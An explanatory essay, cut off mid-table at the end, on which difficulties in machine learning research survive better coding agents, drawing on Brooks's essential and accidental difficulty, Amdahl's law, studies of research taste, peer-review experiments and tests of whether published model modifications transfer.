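# What Stays Hard in Machine Learning Research When the Tools Improve

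## Essential and accidental difficulty in a machine learning project

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to data rather than writing rules for them. To make a program that recognises cats or continues a sentence, a researcher chooses a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer adjusts them until the model's output matches a large set of examples. Researchers in the field look for methods that make this work better, or try to explain why it works. Most of this research is done by experiment, which means changing part of the method, training a model and measuring whether the result improved.

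Shared software libraries took over most of the numerical programming for such experiments, and AI agents (AI models that act over many steps, for example by writing code, running experiments and reading the results) now take over much of the rest. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher was using coding agents every day by mid-August 2026. But easier programming need not make research easier in the same proportion. Four difficulties might remain: choosing a question worth asking, predicting which ideas will work, waiting for experiments that need scarce processor time (compute), and telling a real improvement from a fluke. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI, mentions two obstacles of this kind that tests of AI agents tend to leave out: ambiguous goals and the long time it takes to learn whether a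 change to an algorithm really improved the model.

### Brooks's distinction

Software engineers had much the same argument forty years ago, and the vocabulary comes from Frederick P. Brooks Jr., a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) asked why software productivity rose so slowly when the price-performance of computer hardware had improved about a millionfold in thirty years. He took the terms "essential" and "accidental" from Aristotle. Essential difficulties are inherent in the problem and would remain even with perfect tools, while accidental difficulties come from the tools and methods people happen to use, and better ones can remove them. The word "accidental" misled some readers, and Brooks explained in his 1995 chapter *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* that he meant something close to "incidental", not "by chance".

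Brooks used "essence" to mean the interlocking concepts behind a program: what data it holds, how the items relate, and which procedures act on them. If two teams wrote the same payroll system in different programming languages, the concepts would be the same, and both teams would have to decide what to pay an employee who leaves halfway through the month. In the 1995 chapter, Brooks applies the same distinction to errors. Failing to recognise an exception is a conceptual flaw, while a mistake in allocating memory is a flaw in representing the concept.

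He gave four reasons why the concepts stay hard. Software is complex in an unusual way because programmers merge parts that are alike, so a bigger program has more different parts rather than more copies of the same ones. It has to conform to institutions and other systems that many people designed without a common principle. It changes constantly as users find new purposes for it. It also has no natural shape in space, so no single drawing can show all of it the way a floor plan shows a building.

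In Brooks's account, the great advances before 1986 had removed accidental difficulties. High-level programming languages, which most observers credited with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, freed programmers from thinking about registers and disk channels. Time-sharing, which let people use a computer interactively, ended the long wait between handing in a program and seeing its output. But a language can at most supply every construct the programmer already has in mind, and the hard part, he wrote, is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He raised the same objection to program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof takes the specification for granted, and arriving at the right one was most of the work.

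Brooks still saw ways to reduce the essential difficulty. He recommended buying software instead of building it, and testing early prototypes with clients, who cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it. He also wanted organisations to cultivate great designers, whose results he estimated to be nearly ten times better than those of average designers.

### The arithmetic of removing work

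Brooks treated the time a job takes as the sum of each component's frequency multiplied by its duration. If accidental work makes up a share *a* of the total, removing all of it leaves 1 − *a* of the time, so the job goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A tenfold gain is therefore possible only if accidental work filled at least nine tenths of the time, and Brooks thought it filled far less.

Hardware designers already knew the argument. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, pointed out that extra processors do nothing for the part of a computation that has to run in sequence, and estimated that the housekeeping of data, which looked sequential to him, accounted for 40% of executed instructions. His paper contains no equations. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, supply the modern formula, commonly written as

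S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the work that an improvement speeds up, *s* is how many times faster that work becomes, and *S* is the overall speedup. As *s* grows without limit, *S* approaches 1/(1 − p).

Engineering might take up five weeks of a ten-week research project. If new tools make the engineering ten times as fast, those five weeks shrink to half a week, and the project takes five and a half weeks. Even if the engineering becomes instantaneous, the project still takes five weeks, so better coding tools can at most double its speed.

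| Share of the project that the tool speeds up | Whole-project speedup if that share goes 10 times as fast | Whole-project speedup if that share becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If engineering takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, it then takes one eleventh of the new total, and everything else takes ten elevenths. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its own researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, and compute may matter more as other limits ease. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work, replacing processors with agents and the sequential part of a task with the novel part.

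The formula simplifies by treating the steps as sequential. A researcher can start a second project while the first project's model trains, but usually can't do other work while thinking through a problem.

### Who measured the essential share?

The algebra is sound, but people disagree about the value of *p*. In the 1995 chapter, Brooks called the split between essential and accidental difficulty "a question of fact" that measurement could in principle settle. He put the accidental part at half or less of the total, but added that this was "my opinion, and that is all".

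In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the programmer Dan Luu objects that Brooks assumed how much of the difficulty was essential, then derived a limit on all future progress from that assumption. Luu estimates that far more than nine tenths of his own daily work is accidental difficulty. One of his examples is a query over a company's records of how its software uses computing resources. Each query used about a year of one processor's time but finished in minutes because it ran on many machines. Luu calculates that in 1986 it would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, of which, by one count, only 27 ever existed. Nobody in 1986 would have considered the task, so nobody could have listed that obstacle as accidental difficulty.

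Luu's percentages are one engineer's estimates for work that consists largely of moving and plotting data. Like Brooks's, they are not measurements. Luu's argument about unattempted tasks does not depend on them. Anyone who calculates the accidental share from current projects leaves out the projects that are not feasible with current tools.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories had raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three physics programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula gives roughly 110 to 200 for such programs because it assumes a fixed problem size, whereas Gustafson let the problem grow with the number of processors. Scientists with a larger machine run a finer simulation in the same time, and processors can share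 nearly all the added work. Researchers with faster coding tools may likewise run more experiments per project instead of finishing sooner. The twofold limit in the ten-week example applies only if the project's contents stay the same.

The boundary between essence and accident can also shift. In *Reducing Essential Complexity*, Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and teacher, describes how engineers once built computer vision systems as long chains of hand-designed steps, each extracting some feature of the image or transforming its geometry. With deep learning, they instead collect data and train a neural network with many layers. Designing those chains was conceptual work by Brooks's definition, and most of it disappeared because the new method changed what people had to design. Ng still counts deciding what problem to solve among the essential work that remains. Designing feature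 extractors was essential to building a vision system by hand but never to recognising a cat, so whether a difficulty is essential depends on how the problem is stated.

### A small project from beginning to end

Unlike software engineering, machine learning research delivers a finding, and the code is apparatus for producing it. Brooks (1996) contrasted the two kinds of work in a 1994 lecture, published as *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*: "The scientist builds in order to study; the engineer studies in order to build." In a machine learning project, the concepts that correspond to Brooks's essence are the question, the comparison that would answer it, and the inference from the numbers.

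In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, list more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies. They group the tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. They also rate each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but they call the ratings subjective and invite corrections.

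All six are visible in a project that fits into a day. Sundial's *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026) logs an attempt to improve a small language model with autoresearch, a framework by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An AI agent edits the code that trains the model, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improves.

In the **decide** phase, someone has to settle what is worth finding out. Here the choice of framework had already set the goal, which was to reach the lowest score in five minutes of training. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits, so lower is better. A fixed test like this, with a scoring rule that lets people compare methods, is called a benchmark. A project that inherits its benchmark avoids the difficulty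 of choosing a question, which belongs to this phase.

**Design.** Researchers next choose which ideas to try. The log records a higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the parameters at each step), a deeper model (more layers), and a smaller batch (less data processed before each adjustment). They have to choose before seeing the evidence, so predicting what will work is a difficulty of the design phase. It is also a difficulty of the decide phase when a laboratory chooses between whole lines of work.

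**Build.** The agent turned each idea into edits to a single training script. In a larger project, this phase also includes building datasets and the software that spreads a model over many processors. Coding tools affect this phase most directly, and none of the four candidate difficulties originates in it.

**Run.** A training run is one complete execution of the process that fits a model to data. The first run used the unmodified code as a baseline, the existing method to which a new one is compared, and scored 1.1186. The run with the higher learning rate scored 1.0776, the deeper model scored 1.1471, and the smaller batch scored 1.0591. Each run took five minutes on a rented processor, so the wait was short. With a large model, a single run can occupy many processors for weeks while other experiments queue behind it.

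**Analyze.** The smaller batch scored 1.0591, against 1.0776 for the larger one (lower is better), but the difference could be due to chance. A training run depends on random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and changing it changes the score even when the method is the same. The first session of the log has four experiments, with only one run for each setting. The gap of 0.0185 is good evidence for the smaller batch only if changing the seed typically moves the score by much less than that. An agent that keeps every edit with a lower score can therefore keep edits that scored lower only by chance.

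Repetition does not fix every error in this phase. One that it can leave in place is a confound, a difference between two experiments, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a post on a personal blog, describes how an agent lowered the score from 2.5471 to 0.9145 in about twenty experiments under the same five-minute limit. The best model had 11.5 million parameters and completed 3,274 training steps, while the baseline had 30.7 million parameters and completed 21 steps. The blogger reports both differences, and the result is sound as an answer to which model is best after five minutes of training. But even if the code has no bugs, the comparison can't show whether small models learn better than large ones, because the large model had barely begun to learn. Sundial's rejection of the deeper model may have a similar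 cause, since extra layers make each step slower and leave time for fewer of them.

Finally, the researcher **reports the result**. Reporting creates none of the four difficulties, but it can hide one. If the blog post had omitted the step counts, its readers could not have noticed the confound.

### Three questions for each candidate

Brooks's definition asks people to imagine perfect tools, and the answer depends on which imperfection they imagine away. Three questions keep the possibilities apart:

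- Would the difficulty remain if code were free, instant and correct?
- Would it remain for a much better researcher?
- Would it remain with much more compute?

The question about code is Brooks's test applied to research. "Correct" has to mean that the program does what the researcher specified, because a correct program can still carry out a badly specified comparison, as the blog's example shows. A difficulty that disappears under this test is clearly accidental, and coding agents can remove it even if they are good only at coding.

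Compute needs its own question because it fits awkwardly into Brooks's classification. He counted slow turnaround as an accidental difficulty, and judged that even with a machine ten times faster, thinking would still be the main activity of a programmer's day. In 1986, waiting delayed the result of a programmer's work, but in machine learning the run produces the result, and better code cannot supply the processors. Compute can also substitute for skill. With enough of it, the blogger could have trained both models to the end, and Sundial could have repeated every setting with twenty seeds.

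Earlier tools such as compilers and libraries speed up the expression of an idea but leave the idea to a person. In Amdahl's formula, they raise *s* and leave *p* roughly unchanged. A general AI system may also take over part of the thinking, which raises *p*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, separates these two effects. It defines efficiency as the output per unit of compute on an automated task, and capability as the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the table above, when half the project is automated, making that half instantaneous instead of ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 2. Extending the tenfold gain to nine tenths of the project raises it from 1.8 to 5.3. The model's equations assume that AI never automates every task, which is not evidence that some human task must always remain.

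Recent work on computer systems shows that the boundary between essential and accidental difficulty is already blurring. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes AI tools that automate implementation and some debugging, and predicts that researchers will spend more time choosing problems and formulating them precisely. This fits Brooks's distinction. But in one of the paper's case studies, on load balancing, the tool OpenEvolve also did design work, which Brooks considered essential, by finding an algorithm that beat the best existing one.

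Brooks's remarks about great designers also suggest that ability can reduce much of the difficulty he called essential. If the best designers do the conceptual work nearly ten times better than average ones, an AI system with enough ability could reduce that difficulty too. Ability may not help at all with other difficulties. When only an experiment can settle a question, even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the result.

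Brooks expected little from AI. In 1986 he wrote that techniques for recognising speech had little in common with those for recognising images, and he could not see either making much difference to programming. He was more hopeful about expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules collected from human specialists. He thought their most powerful contribution would be to give beginners the experience of the best programmers, though building one required having an expert. Luu notes that neural networks have since come to handle both speech and images, so one of Brooks's reasons no longer holds. His more important reason was that expressing a program was never the hard part. That is an argument against expecting much from a tool that only helps with expression, but it applies much less to a system that also proposes the design.

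In his 1994 lecture, Brooks observed that rule-based systems became very hard to maintain beyond about 3,000 rules, and he argued that "a machine and a mind can beat a mind-imitating machine working by itself". If a computer ever defeated the world chess champion, he wanted a rematch in which the champion had a suitable computer tool, and he would bet on the champion. In September 2026 OpenAI still described its research as a partnership of that kind, in which agents carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

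## Choosing which question to work on

The people who set priorities in a laboratory rely on what researchers call taste, which is the skill of judging which questions and ideas are worth pursuing before the evidence is in. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), written for newcomers to the field, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman ranks taste above technical ability. He thinks that when exceptionally clever and hard-working people fail to do great research, it is mainly because they work on unimportant problems. Faster coding does not help them much, because it only lets them finish the unimportant project sooner.

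### What makes a problem important

The mathematician Richard Hamming spent thirty years at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and tried to work out why some of his colleagues did great work while others of equal ability did not. He concluded in *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems he does not expect to matter. Hamming asked the chemists he sat with at lunch what the important problems in their field were, later which of those problems they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important.

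For Hamming, a problem with large consequences is important only if the researcher has "a reasonable attack" on it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have earned anyone a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody knew how to start. The best scientists he knew kept ten to twenty big problems in mind and dropped everything else when a new idea suggested how to solve one.

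By this definition, better tools can change which problems are important. If an agent can build in an afternoon an experiment that once needed a team of programmers, some questions that were impractical become worth choosing. The researcher then has more candidates, so choosing among them takes more work.

Schulman distinguishes two ways of choosing a project. In idea-driven work, a researcher reads how someone did X and thinks of a way to do X better. In goal-driven work, the researcher picks something that no system can do yet and solves whatever problems stand in the way. He recommends goal-driven work to most people. Researchers all over the world read the same papers and get similar ideas, so idea-driven work carries a high risk that someone else will publish first. A specific goal leads to questions that others are not asking, but the researcher may reach it through a special trick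 that offers no insight into other problems.

Schulman's own example is his goal of teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. While he was working on it, the company DeepMind showed that a technique called Q-learning could learn to play Atari video games, and many researchers rushed to improve Q-learning on the same games. Schulman had already tried it and decided that it did not suit running, so he stayed with a different family of methods, which led to the algorithms he is now best known for. Earlier, he had worked on getting a robot to tie knots. The most influential result of that project was a method for planning movements, which he developed for a subproblem that came up along the way.

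### Why the choice is hard to score

Researchers can score a training run, but they have no comparable measure of whether they chose a good question. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021) attributes this to the time it takes to test an idea, often months, which leaves researchers with only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. He suggests quicker substitutes, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or watching what happens when other people publish an idea the researcher also had. He expects this feedback to be less reliable but far more plentiful.

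Even after finishing a project, a researcher cannot tell from a negative result whether the question or the attempt was at fault. Schulman points out that a good idea may show no promise because one detail is wrong, while other ideas fail however long anyone works on them.

The value of an answer also depends on what other people do. A method matters more if others build on it, and less if a rival publishes it first or a different line of work makes it obsolete. Schulman's rule of thumb is that people will only bother to use a 10% improvement if it takes about two lines of code.

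The hardest part of judging a choice of question is knowing what the alternative would have produced. A researcher who works on A instead of B sees only what A produces, but the quality of the choice depends on the difference between the two. Hamming tells a story, which he could not vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission but had not analysed it because they were busy building more equipment. They could see what they had missed only because scientists in Europe discovered fission first. For most neglected questions, no other group does the work that would show what they were worth.

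### How far experts agree about finished papers

Expert opinion could stand in for the missing score if experts agreed about which research is valuable. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested whether they do. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, in which the 2014 organisers picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each paper to two committees that worked independently. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with more papers and did not tell the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports their results.

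If the committees each accepted a share *p* of the papers at random, they would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them.

| Year | Papers judged twice | Committees disagreed | Expected by chance | Accepted papers that the other committee turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 166 | 43 (25.9%) | 37.5% | 49% |
| 2021 | 882 | 203 (23.0%) | 35.1% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

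Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' scores. They modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation that remains after removing leniency is personal opinion.

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. The near-zero figure somewhat overstates the failure, because accepted papers all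 have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Reviewers also score rigour and clarity, not just the value of the question. But they could see each paper's results, which nobody can do when choosing a project.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked experts to rate research ideas that were still only proposals, without telling them whether a person or an AI system had written each one. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 short seed ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than those of human researchers.

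The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas were any good in practice. It randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI system had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

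| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but the difference is not statistically significant when each idea is given one average score. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it does not establish whether the human ideas were better.

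Changes made while carrying out the projects explain little of the drop. The researchers mostly adjusted details such as datasets and sample sizes. In six of the AI projects they replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, but the result holds without those six. The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Once they read the finished paper, they could see that the method barely beat a simple alternative, needed too much computing, or had not been compared with a strong baseline.

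The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and covered only techniques for prompting language models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models would propose. The finding about the judges is less dated. Experts who read the proposals could not reliably tell which ones would turn into good papers, and for most measures the scores before the work correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards.

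### Training a model on the field's verdicts

Even if individual experts are unreliable, a model might still learn from the combined behaviour of thousands of them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations summed over all future years. As a practical substitute, they used existing citation counts to form 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had clearly more citations. They then trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, rewarding each correct answer. In testing, a model had to pick the more cited paper in both orders of presentation to be marked correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

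This training improved their best model from 69.7% to 82.7%. On papers from 2025, which came out after the training period, it reached 83.1%. It also picked the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs submitted to another leading conference, ICLR, though it was trained only on citations. Fame does not explain all of this, since the gains persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor. General models are good at the task without special training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% overall and 87.5% in computer science, where the specially trained model scored 83.5%. But GPT-5.4 is newer than the papers in that test, and its training data may include later work that cites them.

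Tong and colleagues next trained a second model to propose follow-up ideas, using a trained judge to provide the rewards. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those it proposed before training in 81.5% of cases. Nobody carried the ideas out, and given what happened to the highly rated AI ideas in the Stanford study, this preference is weak evidence that the ideas would lead to good research.

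Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, reject citations as a measure because they arrive years late and partly reflect how visible the authors and their laboratories are. They gave eight models the goal and results of a recent project and asked which of two directions it should take next. One came from the project's own authors and the other from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' direction in both orders of presentation for 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In a pilot with ten people, 61.1% of choices matched the authors', but each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would have given 50%.

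Agreement with the authors is also a doubtful measure. A rule that always picks the option whose wording is closer to the project description would agree with them in 80% of pairs, more often than any of the models did. The authors may also have been wrong about what to do next, and nobody ran both directions to check.

### Can taste be learned from past outcomes?

One view is that research taste is a forecasting skill like any other. Experienced researchers have seen many ideas succeed and fail, and a model that sees far more of them should eventually forecast better. If this is right, the model's accuracy should rise with the number of examples, hold up on papers from later years, and carry over to the choice of new projects.

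The first two predictions have come true. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they added training data, and that it held up on later papers. Disagreement among reviewers is also a weak objection, because their differences tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of examples. A model can therefore learn the average verdict even if no single reviewer gives it reliably.

The opposing view is that the available feedback is too slow, too sparse and too biased toward published successes. A citation dataset includes only projects that someone chose, finished and published. It leaves out abandoned projects and untried questions, and adding more papers of the same kind does not correct that bias. The abstracts also report results, which a researcher choosing a project does not yet have. On this view, models would become good at recognising what a successful paper looks like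 but stay much worse at picking projects. Their proposals would be plausible, conventional and similar to one another.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with 2026 papers from the same areas. A separate model checked whether the ideas matched on points such as the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The proposals resembled the 2026 papers only 18% as much as those papers resembled one another, and collecting up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

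Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that matched no published paper were opportunities everyone had missed. Experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and they rated the unmatched proposals lowest. The models were much better at finding the problems that people went on to study than at finding the approaches, and the experts marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success. This suggests that the models have more trouble predicting what will work than finding a topic. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because human authors could also draw on work that appeared during 2026, and the six models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

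Larger and newer models did better in another test, but they also stayed close to what they had read. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed and ranked five small experiments. Two AI judges checked whether each experiment was new, and three AI auditors assessed its soundness and value after it had run. Of the 415 proposed experiments, 194 were judged sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, the four larger models each worked once alone and once as a team, and they ranked the same experiment first all eight times. Schulman saw this risk in idea-driven research, where people who read the same papers arrive at the same ideas.

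The models' rankings added little. Their first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model had written down first worked about as well. The difference was 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). All these judgements came from AI models, and Kanke had no human researchers for comparison. He also cites a test by Anthropic in which AI judges matched experts' preferences among safety research proposals little better than chance.

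Both views allow for quick learning where feedback is quick, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found rapid progress in such a setting. They gave models a fixed research problem and measured how much compute each model's choice of experiments required to match a human expert's score. By their definition, a model that needs half as much compute as the expert has twice the taste. The leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the problem and the score are given in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well models choose a question.

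The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can collect the missing outcomes. For small experiments, researchers now can. A separate agent attempted all of the experiments in Kanke's study, including the ones ranked last, and a set of five cost about $15 when a single agent proposed them. These records include the failures and rejected options that citation data leave out. Free code and more compute would make it possible to collect such records for somewhat larger questions, but not for a research programme that takes five years and whose value depends on what other laboratories do in the meantime. For choices on that scale, the sceptics have the stronger argument so far, although it also applies to human researchers, who learn from a few slow outcomes too and, the NeurIPS results suggest, have not learned very much from them.

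### What an assistant contributes today

A researcher looking for a question can already hand much of the preparation to an AI assistant, which can search the literature, list the obvious next steps from a paper, and draft small experiments to test them. Almost half of the experiments in Kanke's study counted as sound, valuable and new. Checking a new paper's claims for a few dollars each is useful even when the checks are obvious. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they were poor judges of when a question had been answered.

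Laboratories still seem to leave the choice of research question to people. OpenAI reports that planning is a small part of what its agents do. Kanke cites an early 2026 assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which METR saw no sign that any of four leading AI companies left research agendas or budget decisions to agents. In September 2026 Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said on a podcast with Patel that research still gets held up where models have worse judgement than people or cannot check their own work well enough (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

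Better forecasts would not settle what researchers should aim for. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei recalls that he began his career by trying to get as many papers as possible into conferences, and that some of his work in 2021 was incremental as a result. A model that predicts acceptances or citations could have helped him pursue that goal more efficiently, but its predictions would not have given him a reason to choose a different one.

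## Predicting what will work before trying it

Once researchers have chosen a question, they have to decide which changes to the model or its training are worth trying. For most changes, they can't calculate in advance whether the change will work, the way an engineer can calculate whether a thicker beam will hold up a bridge.

Results are hard to predict partly because the parts of a training method interact. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,653 experiments from nine research set-ups. One case involves a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the rule that uses each batch of data to adjust the model's parameters). A statistical method that looks up similar past experiments predicted that the variant would improve a small language model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because changes of this kind had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant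 made the model 0.036 bits per byte worse. Nanochat already used Muon, so the variant had no weaker optimizer to replace.

The same change can also help a small model and ruin a larger one. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested HybridNorm, which alters the points at which a model rescales the numbers passing through its layers. HybridNorm improved a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 24 layers, but on a model with 3 billion parameters and 28 layers, training broke down with all three seeds. Researchers had known since 2020 that this kind of rescaling can let the numbers grow out of control in deep models. The theory explained the failure well afterwards, but it had not predicted whether 28 layers would be too many for this recipe.

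### Do published improvements carry over?

The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers proposed dozens of modifications to it in the first few years after 2017, when it was published, but practitioners ignored most of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt the modifications in one codebase and trained a model with each, using the same text and almost the same settings. They also kept most of the models close to a 223-million-parameter baseline in either number of parameters or amount of arithmetic. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

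Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished training with a lower loss (the prediction error that training reduces) than the baseline's 1.838. Five of these beat the baseline by 0.011 or less. Another five were versions of a single idea, adding a gate to one part of each layer. Four others had extra parameters or ran much more slowly, and the last used a simpler way of rescaling.

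Narang and colleagues checked whether poor implementation explained the failures. They wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, one of the modifications that had failed. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the better one reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182 after the same number of steps. Several of the modifications that did help came from people working in the same codebase, which suggests that gains can depend on unreported details of the surrounding code.

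Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications, nearly all of which their inventors had presented as improvements. They scored each modified model by its average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than the usual variation between seeds, but with 19 comparisons some will do so by luck. After a correction for this, only two gains remained, from HybridNorm and from a change to the attention mechanism called Softpick. Softpick also helped at 3 billion parameters. Five modifications were reliably worse than the baseline.

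These tests are strict, because neither team tuned the settings for each modification, except for the Universal Transformer, and some inventors had reported gains only in far larger models. Still, a researcher who adds a published improvement to a different model should expect it to do nothing most of the time, and untested ideas have not even been selected for publication.

### What a scaling curve can forecast

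Researchers can predict one thing fairly well: how the loss falls when they train the same kind of model with more compute. It roughly follows a power law,

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here *C* is the compute and *E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. *A* sets the size of the removable part, and *α* sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. A laboratory can fit *E*, *A* and *α* to a series of small runs and extend the curve to a large one.

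The curve does not rank new ideas, because its constants apply to only one recipe. Suppose that in a small run the removable part of the loss is 0.40 with recipe 1 and 0.44 with recipe 2, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 20% with recipe 1 and 25% with recipe 2. With ten times the compute, recipe 1 is still better, at 0.32 against 0.33. With a hundred times the compute, recipe 2 is better, at 0.248 against 0.256. Researchers would have to train models with recipe 2 at several sizes to learn that it improves faster.

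Some training runs are hard to forecast even after they have started. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares ways of predicting how a run's curve will continue, on a scale where 0 means no better than assuming the curve stays at its last value. A power-law fit scored 0.44 on ordinary training and fine-tuning runs, but only 0.04 on reinforcement learning runs.

Loss also doesn't fully predict what a model can do. Sigmoid attention, one of the modifications Zhao and colleagues tested, raised the loss by just 2.4% but reduced average accuracy from 48% to 32%.

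### What a better guess is worth

Researchers therefore rely on judgement, and even fairly poor judgement can save a lot of work. The hit rate is the share of tried ideas that are real improvements. At a hit rate of 10%, close to the two in 19 that Zhao and colleagues found, a researcher needs ten trials on average for each success.

Now suppose that someone screens the ideas first, and that this filter passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 are good and 90 are bad. The filter passes 8 good ideas and 36 bad ones, so the hit rate among the 44 that remain is 18%, and a success takes 5.5 trials. The price is a fifth of the good ideas. In general, if *h* is the original hit rate and the filter passes a share *t* of good ideas and *f* of bad ones, the new hit rate is

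h′ = h × t / (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

| Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Hit rate | Trials per success | Good ideas lost |
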